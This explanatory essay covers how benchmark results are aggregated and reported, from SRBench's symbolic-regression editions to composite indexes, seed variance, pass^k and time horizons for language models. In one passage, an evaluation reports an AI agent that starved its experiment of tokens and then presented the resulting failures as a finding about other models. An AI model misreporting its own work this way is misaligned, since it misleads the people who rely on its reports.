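estimate = w × (mean on this dataset) + (1 − w) × (overall mean)

w = variance between datasets / (variance between datasets + error variance of this dataset's mean)

Suppose a method leads by 5 points on one dataset and by 1 point overall. If the two variances are equal, w is 0.5 and the estimated lead on that dataset is 3 points. A noisier result would move further toward the overall mean. Adjusting the estimates this way makes a lucky result on one dataset less likely to look like a special strength. The paper proves that, in this simplified setting, these estimates have a lower expected squared error than the separate means, even with correlated folds.

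Shrinkage can also understate the strength of a real specialist. To reduce this risk, the model uses a distribution that allows for occasional extreme differences. Reporting the unadjusted mean next to the estimate shows readers how much shrinkage changed the result.

The results can also depend heavily on the prior. Longjohn and colleagues illustrate a hierarchical model with an invented comparison of two models on three tasks. Model B is truly 2.5 percentage points better on the first task and equal on the others. The hierarchical model detects this difference, which a bootstrap misses. But the prior already assumed an accuracy of about 52.5% for Model B and 50% for Model A, and it had as much weight as 4,000 answers per task, while the first task had only 200 questions. If the prior had assumed 50% for both models with the same weight, Model B's estimated average lead would have been about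 0.1 points instead of 1.3. Researchers should therefore give competing methods the same prior unless they have independent evidence for a difference, and check whether other reasonable priors lead to the same conclusion.

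## How the symbolic regression benchmark SRBench changed its reporting

Symbolic regression researchers have moved from reporting overall averages toward reporting results for each dataset in their benchmark, SRBench. In 2021 they reported medians and ranks over 122 datasets. In 2025 they used far fewer datasets and showed more detail for each. They released the raw results both times, so others could check the new plots. The SRBench project page lists the 2021 edition as version 2.0, but Aldeia and colleagues use "SRBench 2.0" for the 2025 edition.

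### Why formula size matters

*SRBench++* (2024) explains that symbolic regression is appealing because it can produce a formula that is nearly as accurate as a neural network and that people can understand in detail. Given measurements of mass, acceleration and force, a method might return F = m × a, the example in *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare* (2026). The right-hand side has three nodes (m, × and a). A formula with 3,000 nodes could fit just as well, but it would be too long for people to understand.

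In the paper on the first SRBench, *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021) add that people can analyze how a formula behaves outside the range of the data, for example whether it levels off or repeats. They also warn that size is only a stand-in for interpretability, since a short formula can still be obscure or wrong.

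A smaller formula can be more accurate than a larger one. In his doctoral thesis, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, Guilherme Aldeia compares two formulas for a dataset about yachts. One has 15 nodes and a test error of 2.08. The other, from a search that simplified formulas as it ran, has 9 nodes and a test error of 1.98.

Node counts also depend on notation. The expression x × x has three nodes, but square(x) has two. La Cava and colleagues therefore measured size both before and after simplifying each formula with SymPy, an algebra program. Aldeia and colleagues merged constants but otherwise left the formulas unchanged, because SymPy's simplification can make a formula longer.

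### The 2021 report

La Cava and colleagues compared 14 symbolic regression methods with seven other machine-learning methods on 122 "black-box" datasets, for which the benchmark provides no correct formula. They ran each method ten times on each dataset. The random seed for each run determined both the method's random choices and the split between training and test data. A separate test used 130 datasets generated from known equations.

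For the black-box datasets, SRBench took the median R² of the ten runs on each dataset and plotted the mean of the 122 medians. It plotted formula size and training time the same way. Another plot showed each method's median rank for R² against its median rank for size, with the Pareto front marked.

Operon had the highest accuracy. SBP-GP and FEAT came next with similar accuracy, but FEAT's formulas were significantly smaller. Apart from SBP-GP, the five most accurate symbolic methods produced models 10 to 1,000 times smaller than those of methods that combine many decision trees. Operon, GP-GOMEA and DSR formed the Pareto front.

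The 2021 report therefore gave more than a single accuracy ranking. It also kept the two kinds of dataset separate, which showed that AI Feynman, a method designed for physics equations, performed very differently on each. It came last on the black-box datasets, but on the known equations it found the exact formula 53% of the time when the data had no added noise, compared with 27% for the next-best method.

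The black-box summaries still hid a lot. In the running example, the mean of the dataset medians puts B ahead of A because the medians are unaffected by B's one failure on each of D1 and D2. A Pareto front based on median ranks leaves out C.

### Half the datasets came from one family

Of the 122 black-box datasets, 62 were Friedman datasets, a family of synthetic problems that vary in noise, number of rows and number of features. They made up 51% of the weight in the mean.

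The Friedman datasets could affect the median rank even more. The median of 122 ranks is the average of the 61st and 62nd. A method that came first on all 62 Friedman datasets and last on the other 60 would have a median rank of 1, the best possible. A method with the opposite results would have a median rank of 21, the worst possible. Mean scores would differ much less. A method that scored 0.9 on the Friedman datasets and 0.5 on the others would have a mean of 0.703, and one with those scores swapped would have a mean of 0.697.

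In 2022, Grant Dick criticized SRBench for presenting its results in aggregate. In 2023, Fabrício de França reported that the large share of Friedman datasets had biased the results, as Aldeia and colleagues recount. The project's website now lets readers view the 2021 results for the Friedman datasets, for the others, or for all datasets, so they can see whether a method's overall position depends on the Friedman datasets.

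Looking at groups of datasets can also reveal faults in a method. In *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization*, De França (2025) describes one in his own method, TIR, which ranked close to the best on the whole benchmark. On some small datasets, certain seeds produced a perfect R² of 1 on the training data and a negative R² on the test data. Penalizing long formulas on small datasets improved the results. He later replaced the penalty with a search that treats accuracy and formula size as separate goals. This helped on part of the benchmark, but the improvement on small datasets was slight and not statistically significant.

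A third criticism came from Matsubara and colleagues, who pointed out that the data for the known physics equations used uniformly sampled values, which don't resemble real measurements.

### What changed in 2025

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 14 symbolic, 7 others | 25 symbolic |
| Black-box datasets | 122 | 12 |
| Datasets with a known or proposed formula | 130 | 12 |
| Runs per dataset | 10 | 30 |
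| Limit per black-box run | 500,000 evaluations or 48 hours | 6 hours of tuning and 1 hour of training |
| Main accuracy plot | Mean of dataset medians | Performance profile |
| Results for each dataset | Not in the main plots | Heat map and Pareto plots |
| Energy use | Not reported | Estimated |

To choose the twelve black-box datasets, Aldeia and colleagues first removed candidates where every earlier method, or simple linear regression, had scored above 0.99. They grouped the rest into twelve clusters by number of rows, number of features and the earlier methods' scores, and picked the dataset nearest the center of each cluster. They allowed at most a quarter of the twelve to be Friedman datasets, and three are.

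The new selection limits the Friedman family's influence, but each dataset now has a twelfth of the weight. USCrime, with 47 rows, counts as much as a dataset with 31,104 rows. Each cluster also counts equally, no matter how many of the original datasets it represents. Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026) later tested a new method on the benchmark and acknowledged in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-Training Alignment* that twelve datasets leave the averages uncertain.

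The editions are hard to compare because the methods changed. The project page describes the new list as including all 14 earlier symbolic methods, but only ten are among the 25. The missing methods include AI Feynman and SBP-GP, which was the second most accurate method in 2021. Without the non-symbolic methods, readers also can't see how much accuracy they give up by requiring a formula.

### No method wins everywhere

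The heat map has one cell for each method on each dataset. The cell's color shows the area under the profile of all thirty runs, which equals their average R² with negative scores counted as 0. The cell's size shows the size of the formula from only the best run.

No method did very well on every dataset, and none failed on all of them. Some methods with poor overall results were the best on particular datasets. Dataset 557, which has 475 rows and three input variables, shows the trade-off between fit and formula size. FFX, which fits a weighted sum of many simple terms, had the best fit. Rils-Rols, which repeatedly alters a formula and refits its constants, came close with a smaller formula. Someone who needs to explain the formula might prefer Rils-Rols.

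Aldeia's thesis also ranks all 25 methods by R² and by size for every combination of dataset and seed, and then averages the ranks.

| Method | Place by R² (average rank) | Place by size (average rank) |
|---|---|---|
| EQL | 1 (7.5) | 20 |
| PS-Tree | 2 (8.5) | 24 |
| Rils-Rols | 7 (9.3) | 9 (10) |
| Genetic Engine | 16 | 1 or 2 (4.2) |

Rils-Rols is the only method in the top ten on both. EQL, a small neural network built from mathematical operators, comes first by R², but its average rank of 7.5 means that six or seven methods typically beat it in a given comparison. Its formulas are also long: by Otte and colleagues' figures, they average roughly 135 nodes, and PS-Tree's run to thousands.

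The thesis's test for significant differences between average ranks appears to count each combination of dataset and seed as a separate sample. This makes the rank difference needed for significance about 5.5 times smaller (√30) without adding any datasets, so small differences that pass the test are weak evidence about other datasets.

### Comparing formulas with accepted laws

The other twelve datasets contain historical measurements, such as Edwin Hubble's data on galaxies, or data generated from physical laws with added noise. For each dataset, a Pareto plot shows the methods' formulas by R² and size, with a star marking the accepted formula. On almost every dataset, no method's formula dominated the accepted one. Only ITEA recovered an accepted law, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and their pulsation period.

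These plots show why a high R² isn't enough. For Johannes Kepler's data on the planets, the formula closest to the accepted law in accuracy and size had only ten nodes and an R² that rounds to 1.00. But it uses tanh, which levels off at large distances from the Sun, whereas under Kepler's law a planet's orbital period keeps increasing with distance. The dataset has six rows, so holding back a quarter for testing gives a test set of only one or two. Aldeia concludes that many of the near-perfect formulas fit noise instead of the underlying law.

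Otte and colleagues found that the accepted formulas for Hubble's data and for one other set of galaxy measurements have a negative R² on the test data. The benchmark replaces negative values with 0, so the plots don't show how badly these formulas fit.

It's also unclear which run represents each method in these plots. Aldeia and colleagues say the plots show the most accurate formulas, but according to the caption in the thesis, they show the smallest formula from each method's thirty runs. These two selection rules can produce different fronts, and neither shows what a typical run would find.

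In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark for scientific discovery should test whether methods recover the true formula. They describe the 2025 SRBench as focused on ranking methods by predictive accuracy. This is a fair description of the black-box results, but less so of the Pareto plots.

A front drawn only from the tested methods is also limited because all of them might miss a better formula. *Pareto-Optimal Fronts for Benchmarking Symbolic Regression Algorithms* (2025) provides an independent reference for 34 SRBench datasets, using exhaustive search to find the best accuracy any formula can reach at selected sizes.

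Aldeia and colleagues suggest using per-dataset fronts to decide which methods to keep in the benchmark. They would drop a method if nobody maintains its software and it isn't on the front for any black-box dataset.

### Energy use

Aldeia and colleagues estimated energy use from each program's processor and memory activity, and plotted each method's median energy use next to its training time. The two methods that used the most energy were written mainly in Python. Operon, which used the third most, is written in C++, a faster language, but it tunes its settings during training. Methods that ran on graphics processors used about as much energy as the others.

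Some of the fastest methods used more energy than slower ones, so training time alone is not a reliable guide to energy use. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a program that draws 100 watts for ten minutes uses about 17 watt-hours, while one that draws 40 watts for twenty minutes uses about 13.

The energy measurements cover the final training, which could last up to an hour, but not the tuning before it, which could last up to six hours. For methods built on neural networks trained in advance, they also exclude that earlier training, which Aldeia describes as using far more energy than running the finished network. Whether this omission matters depends on how many people reuse the network.

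The energy measurements seem reasonably repeatable. Aldeia had to run the whole benchmark twice because some results from the first attempt weren't saved properly, and he found the two sets of measurements consistent. But each method's median pools datasets with between 6 and 31,104 rows, so users can't tell from it how much energy a method would use on a dataset of a particular size.

### A profile of the best case

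The main accuracy plot in the 2025 report is a performance profile, but it shows the maximum over the thirty runs instead of every run. Aldeia and colleagues describe the maximum as the best score on each dataset. Otte and colleagues, who used the benchmark's own code to draw their plots, describe a different calculation. It starts with one curve per seed, covering all twelve datasets, and keeps the highest of the thirty curves at each level of R². The two calculations can give very different results. Suppose that a method reaches an R² of 0.8 in only one of its thirty runs on each dataset, each time with a different seed:

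| What the plot shows | Height of the curve at 0.8 |
|---|---|
| All 360 runs | 0.03 |
| Highest of the thirty per-seed curves | 0.08 |
| Best run on each dataset | 1 |

Otte and colleagues ran the code, so their account is better evidence of what the plot contains. If they are right, the curve is at least as high as the curve for single runs and no higher than the curve for the best of thirty runs on each dataset, and it doesn't give a user's chance of success with either one run or thirty.

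Both versions hide how much the results vary between runs. They also reward lucky splits, because each seed determines which rows are in the test data. FFX has no random component, so its thirty results on a dataset differ only because the splits differ. Its best score comes from the easiest split, which a user can't choose for future data.

Otte and colleagues avoid the maximum for these reasons. They also avoid the area under the profile, because it discards the distribution. They instead take the median score of the thirty runs on each dataset and report two averages over the datasets. One is the average rank. The other is improvability, which measures how far a method's error is above the lowest error of any method in the comparison:

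improvability = (error − lowest error) / error

If a method has an error of 1.25 and the best method has an error of 1, its improvability is 20%. Unlike a rank, improvability reflects the size of the difference, but it can change when someone adds a new best method.

Otte and colleagues' own method, RASR, uses a neural network trained in advance on synthetic data to propose formulas. RASR has the best average rank and the lowest average improvability, 7.4%. For comparison with the published results, Otte and colleagues also report areas under the curves. With the median of the per-seed curves, the area is 0.68 for RASR and 0.66 for Rils-Rols. With the maximum, it is 0.75 for RASR and 0.74 for each of six other methods.

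These leads are small. On a curve for one seed, raising R² by 0.24 on one of the twelve datasets adds 0.02 to the area. So although RASR comes first on all four summaries, its lead doesn't show that it would be ahead on a different set of datasets.

Among the benchmark's own 25 methods, the leader depends on the summary:

| Summary of the 2025 results | Leader among the 25 methods |
|---|---|
| Average rank of individual runs | EQL |
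| Average rank of each dataset's median score | Brush |
| Area, median of the per-seed curves | Rils-Rols (0.66) |
| Area, maximum of the per-seed curves | Brush, EPLEX, EQL, GP-GOMEA, ITEA and QLattice (0.74) |

The first row comes from Aldeia's thesis and the others from Otte and colleagues.

### Failed runs

Otte and colleagues also counted the runs that crashed, ran out of time or returned an unusable formula. On the black-box datasets, the 25 methods had 127 failures in 9,000 runs, or 1.4%. This overall rate hides the fact that six methods had all the failures, while the other 19 never failed. PySR failed in all 30 of its runs on the USCrime dataset and Operon failed in 26, but neither failed on any other dataset. This suggests a problem with the dataset or with how the programs handled it, rather than unlucky seeds.

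According to Otte and colleagues, the benchmark has no consistent rule for failed runs. They score each failed run as 0 for accuracy and assign it the median formula size of the method's successful runs on that dataset. If every run failed, they still count the dataset as 0 for accuracy but leave it out of the size average. The choice of rule can change a method's average by more than the difference between the leading methods. If PySR averaged 0.70 on the other eleven datasets, leaving out USCrime would keep its average at 0.70, while scoring USCrime as 0 would lower it to 0.64.

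The summary over seeds determines which failures readers notice. The table assumes that successful runs score above 0.

| Method and dataset | Failed runs out of 30 | Median score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS on lowbwt | 11 | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Operon on USCrime | 26 | 0 | Above 0 |
| PySR on USCrime | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum hides 26 failures out of 30. The median still hides 11, so readers of Otte and colleagues' averages also need their table of failures for each method and dataset.

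They also found some formula sizes recorded as −1 in the released results. If these entries had stayed in the data, failed calculations would have looked like the shortest formulas. Otte and colleagues recalculated the sizes but couldn't recover two of the runs.

They could make these corrections only because the 2025 team had published the result of every run. The project page had less detailed summaries in late November 2026, showing the black-box results as medians with 95% intervals across datasets. Aldeia and colleagues refer readers to the project's website for profiles of individual datasets, but the results pages there still covered the 2021 edition. Readers can use the released files to plot all 360 black-box runs of each method, including the failures, and see how a single run is likely to turn out.

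## Reading composite scores for language models and agents

SRBench's published runs let readers check how a method behaves on each dataset. People who compare language models usually see only a composite score, which averages results over attempts and then over tasks, and then combines benchmarks that test different abilities into one number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines the benchmarks with a weighted average, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines them by fitting a statistical model.

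### A weighted average

The first index multiplies each benchmark score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights for version 5.0.1, which the testing firm introduced in November 2026. Each of four categories counts for 25%:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Tasks × attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with many files | 15% | 91 × 1 |
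| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 5% | 657 × 1 |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | 100 × 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source programs | 15% | 132 × 3 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computing tasks on a command line | 10% | 66 × 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on a command line | 15% | 70 × 3 |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% | 40 × 5 |
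| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual questions | 10% | 3,000 × 1 |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Not guessing on the same questions | 5% | 3,000 × 1 |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard questions from many disciplines | 10% | 1,000 × 1 |

The total can hide very uneven category scores. Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of language models lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. No category score is within five points of the total.

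The tests also award points by different rules. GDP.pdf counts an answer only if it meets every criterion. FrontierCode gives partial credit, but nothing if the code fails an essential check. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which the index converts to a score between 0 and 1:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1

A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.05 to this score and 0.75 points to an index that runs from 0 to 100. If the divisor were 1,000, the same lead would count twice as much, so the conversion acts as a second, less visible weight.

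Artificial Analysis released nine versions of the index between January and November 2026, and scores from different versions are often not comparable. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on one version, according to the newsletter Latent Space, and 53 on a later one, according to *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) from the French site Le Recul. The Le Recul article also found that Fable 5.1's widely quoted lead of 66 to 61 over GPT-6 Astra had become a tie at 53. The 61 is less certain than the other figures because Latent Space attributes it to an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

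Some changes lower scores by design. For version 5.0, Artificial Analysis removed 30 of CritPt's 70 physics problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. The remaining 40 distinguish better between the leading models, but a score on them no longer shows how much of the original test a model can solve.

Equal weights for the four categories are a convention, and few users divide their work evenly among them. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, health care and finance, with weights based on how often each ability appears in that field's tasks. In the finance index, AA-Briefcase counts for 30% instead of 15%. Readers with other needs can apply their own weights to the individual test scores.

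### A fitted scale

A weighted average needs a result from every model on every test. That makes it hard to compare models released years apart, because the old tests become too easy and nobody ran the old models on the new tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, handles missing results by estimating how hard each benchmark is. It uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and in mid-2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

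The method comes from educational testing, where it serves to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI uses the observed scores to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, all together. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases.

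Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one 150, both with a slope of 0.1. Model P has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 73%, while Model Q has taken only the hard one and scored 50%. Averaging the available scores would put P ahead, but the formula gives P a capability of 140 and Q a capability of 150. The comparison works only if other models have taken both benchmarks, since their results show how much harder one is than the other.

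The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 160 doesn't mean that a model is 23% more capable than one at 130. What a point is worth depends on the benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
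| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

To make an ECI score easier to interpret, Epoch AI also publishes a chart that converts it back into expected scores on individual benchmarks.

The fit gives some benchmarks more weight than others, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. It estimates a noise level for each benchmark, so results that don't follow the general pattern have less influence. This limits the damage from a faulty benchmark, but it also reduces the influence of a sound benchmark that measures an unusual ability, because the statistical model has only one capability number and treats everything else as noise.

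Epoch AI reports a 90% interval with every score except those of the two models that anchor the scale. The uncertainty of every other score is relative to those two models. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%.

### What a near-tie can hide

Epoch AI also fits the scale separately to mathematics and software-engineering benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Someone choosing a coding model from the overall index would have picked the one with the lower software-engineering score.

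A lead of two points is also small. On a benchmark whose difficulty matches the two models' capability, it corresponds to a gap of about 4 percentage points if the slope is 0.08 and about 10 if it is 0.21. On ARC-AGI, which is much easier for them, the formula predicts scores of 98.7% and 98.0%. Fitted scores can also change when new results come in. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 had risen to 166 by late October, level with Gemini 4 Argon.

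Two models can have similar scores on an index and still differ in how well they do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. People graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two had roughly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No model met the employee standard on any task.

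A tie on the index doesn't always conceal such a gap. A month earlier, the two models' predecessors had each scored 65% on the same kind of work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. With so few tasks, large differences on two or three could produce a 17-point gap in the average, so readers need the score for each task.

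The hand-graded average is itself an aggregate, the share of grading criteria that a model's work met. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the work is 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful but lowers the average, as it does with CritPt.

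The tendency to guess is another difference that a composite can obscure. Artificial Analysis measures it with the hallucination rate, the share of the questions a model couldn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In October and November 2026, the firm reported these rates for leading models:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
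| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The non-hallucination score has a weight of 5%, so the 55-point difference between the first and last rows changes the index by only 2.75 points. A model could make up that difference by scoring about 18 points higher on FrontierCode. That would be a bad trade for someone who uses a model to look up facts and can't check the answers.

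A report should give accuracy alongside the hallucination rate. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions, the same share as a model that answers 40% correctly and guesses wrong on a sixth of the rest.

### Variation between attempts

A trained language model can give different answers to the same question because it chooses each token partly at random. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects scores on mathematics tests. They ran nine small models, with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using 20 seeds each on AIME'24 (30 competition problems), AMC'23 (40 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems). The seed changed the models' answers but not their training.

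Scores varied across seeds by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23. AIME'24 has 30 questions, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points. The paper describes the variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but 15 is more likely the gap between the best and worst seeds. If the answers vary independently, the standard deviation of a score on 30 questions can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points.

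Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests at least ten times. Published evaluations had used between one and 64 runs, which made their results hard to compare.

Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, also moved average scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five different computer clusters moved its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning, the gains on AIME'24 fell within the original model's variation across seeds.

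*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, by Madaan and colleagues (2024), studied the effect of training seeds by training language models from scratch several times. For small models, presenting multiple-choice questions as text to complete often reduced the variation. Researchers can rarely measure this variation for the largest models, because training one even twice would cost too much. Published intervals for those models usually cover only the variation in answers or in the choice of questions.

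The 2024 mathematics tests are now too easy for leading models, but the tests that replaced them can be just as small. CritPt's hard subset has 40 problems. With five attempts at each problem, the standard deviation of its score is at most 3.5 points. If we do the same calculation for every part of the Intelligence Index except AA-Briefcase, whose Elo rating works differently, the standard deviation of the total is at most about 0.85 points. For the difference between two models, the limit is about 1.2 points. The real figures are probably lower, because models always solve some tasks and never solve others. Even so, a lead of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

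As with seeds and datasets, more attempts at the same problems don't show how a model would do on new ones.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose agent X always solves half of the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the others, while agent Y solves every task half the time. Both average 0.5. Two measures tell them apart:

- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.
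- Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for the best of several runs, and pass^k is p^k. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, pass@k | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X, pass^k | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y, pass@k | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.996 |
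| Y, pass^k | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

Pass@k, like the best of several runs, suits users who can easily recognize a success, for example by running a program's tests or checking a formal proof. Pass^k suits work that an agent repeats without supervision, such as processing the same type of refund every day. For such work, a user can rely on X for half of the tasks, if they know which half, and cannot rely on Y for any.

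Pass^k applies to repeated attempts at the same task. If a user instead gives an agent four tasks picked at random, the chance that it completes all four is 0.06 for both X and Y, because that chance depends only on the average success rate.

The average score isn't enough to calculate either measure. Raising 0.5 to the fourth power gives the right pass^4 for Y but not for X. The researcher has to work out the figure for each task first and then average. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a:

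estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Three successes in five attempts give estimates of 0.9 for pass@2 and 0.3 for pass^2. Putting the observed success rate of 0.6 into the simpler formulas would give 0.84 and 0.36, but these estimates are biased when there are few attempts. The first method can't estimate either measure when k is larger than the number of attempts.

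The tests in the Intelligence Index don't reward consistency between attempts. Most use pass@1, the average success rate of single attempts, so two agents with the same average get the same score even if one is less consistent. Artificial Analysis uses pass^5, which counts a task as solved only if all five attempts succeed, for AA-AnalystAgent, a separate test with 80 data-analysis tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task on each attempt would score about 59% on it. An agent that always solves 59% of the tasks and never solves the rest would get the same score, so a report should give pass@1 next to pass^k.

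GDP.pdf and CritPt also have five attempts per task, enough to calculate pass^5 for those parts of the index. AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA have only one, so their results can't show whether an agent would complete the same project or workflow a second time.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its chance of success falls to 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not how long the model works. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

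To find the horizon, METR gives a model many tasks of different lengths, records which attempts succeed, and fits a logistic curve to the results. With t for the length of a task, h for the horizon and b for the steepness of the curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Epoch AI uses the same kind of curve. Its ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR measures difficulty by human working time, which gives the result a unit that people understand.

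When t equals h, the chance is 50% whatever the steepness. The length at which it is 80% follows from the same formula:

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/b)

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. These figures imply a steepness of about 1. A user who needed an 80% success rate could therefore rely on the model only for tasks about a quarter as long as the headline 50% horizon.

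In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. What this means for a user who needs a high success rate depends on the steepness of the curve. The table shows three possible curves with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. They are illustrations, not METR's estimates:

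| Steepness | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 hours | 9 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 1 | 6.8 hours | 3 hours | 16 minutes |
| 0.5 | 1.7 hours | 20 minutes | 10 seconds |

The further a success rate is from 50%, the more the estimated horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Estimating a 99% horizon directly would take hundreds of attempts at short tasks, and a few faulty tasks that no model could pass would make the estimate unreliable. A report should therefore give both the 50% and 80% horizons, with intervals, and plot the observed success rates next to the curve.

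If the steepness stays at 1, the 80% horizon is two doublings behind the 50% horizon. At the current pace, models would take about seven months to become 80% reliable on tasks they now complete half the time.

A 50% success rate on 27-hour tasks can describe an agent like X or one like Y, because the curve gives only the average success rate at each task length. Publishing the outcome of every attempt at every task would show which one it is.

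## When a single ranking is needed

Even if researchers publish every result, someone still has to decide which method a software package uses by default or which model a company pays for.

### The case for one number

A package can ship with only one default, and its developers don't know what data their users will have. If those data resemble the benchmark's datasets and every lost point of R² matters equally, the method with the highest mean is the right choice, because the mean is the expected score on the next dataset. But lost points often don't matter equally, for example when very bad formulas do disproportionate harm. Developers can still use one number to pick the default and list the datasets on which that method does badly.

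Most readers will skim a table of 1,377 cells and form a rough average of their own, which is probably worse than a calculated one. This is a good reason to put a summary first, but not to leave out the table.

Pooling also reduces noise. The 95% interval for B's mean is 0.57 wide on D1 and 0.27 wide over all four datasets. With five runs per dataset, many apparent specialists stand out only by chance. But a hierarchical model can also reduce noise, and it still gives an estimate for each dataset.

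The strongest argument for a standard aggregate is that it limits selective reporting. An author who can choose among eight summaries, several groups of datasets and different rules for failed runs will usually find some combination in which the new method wins, as the reanalysis by Nießl and colleagues suggests.

Researchers can get the same protection by choosing the summary before they see any results and writing it down with the datasets, the metric, the rules for ties and failed runs, and the result that would count as an improvement. They can still explore the data afterwards if they label those analyses as exploratory. Nießl and colleagues object when researchers report selectively or change the plan later to get the results they hoped for. Researchers can still correct a faulty dataset if they report the results before and after the correction.

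A single official number doesn't prevent selective reporting either. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes undisclosed private testing and selective publication of scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Publishing only the best of several privately tested variants inflates a score, just as picking the best seed does.

### Datasets as voters

Combining results into a ranking resembles an election in which the methods are candidates and each dataset is a voter who ranks them. If a benchmark measures accuracy, speed and size, the metrics can be the voters instead. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three candidates and two voters, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

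- The result is a complete ranking without cycles.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every voter puts X above Y, the result does too.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y, so a third candidate can't affect it.

The last condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Average rank violates it, as an invented example with five datasets shows:

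| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 | Average rank | Average rank without R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
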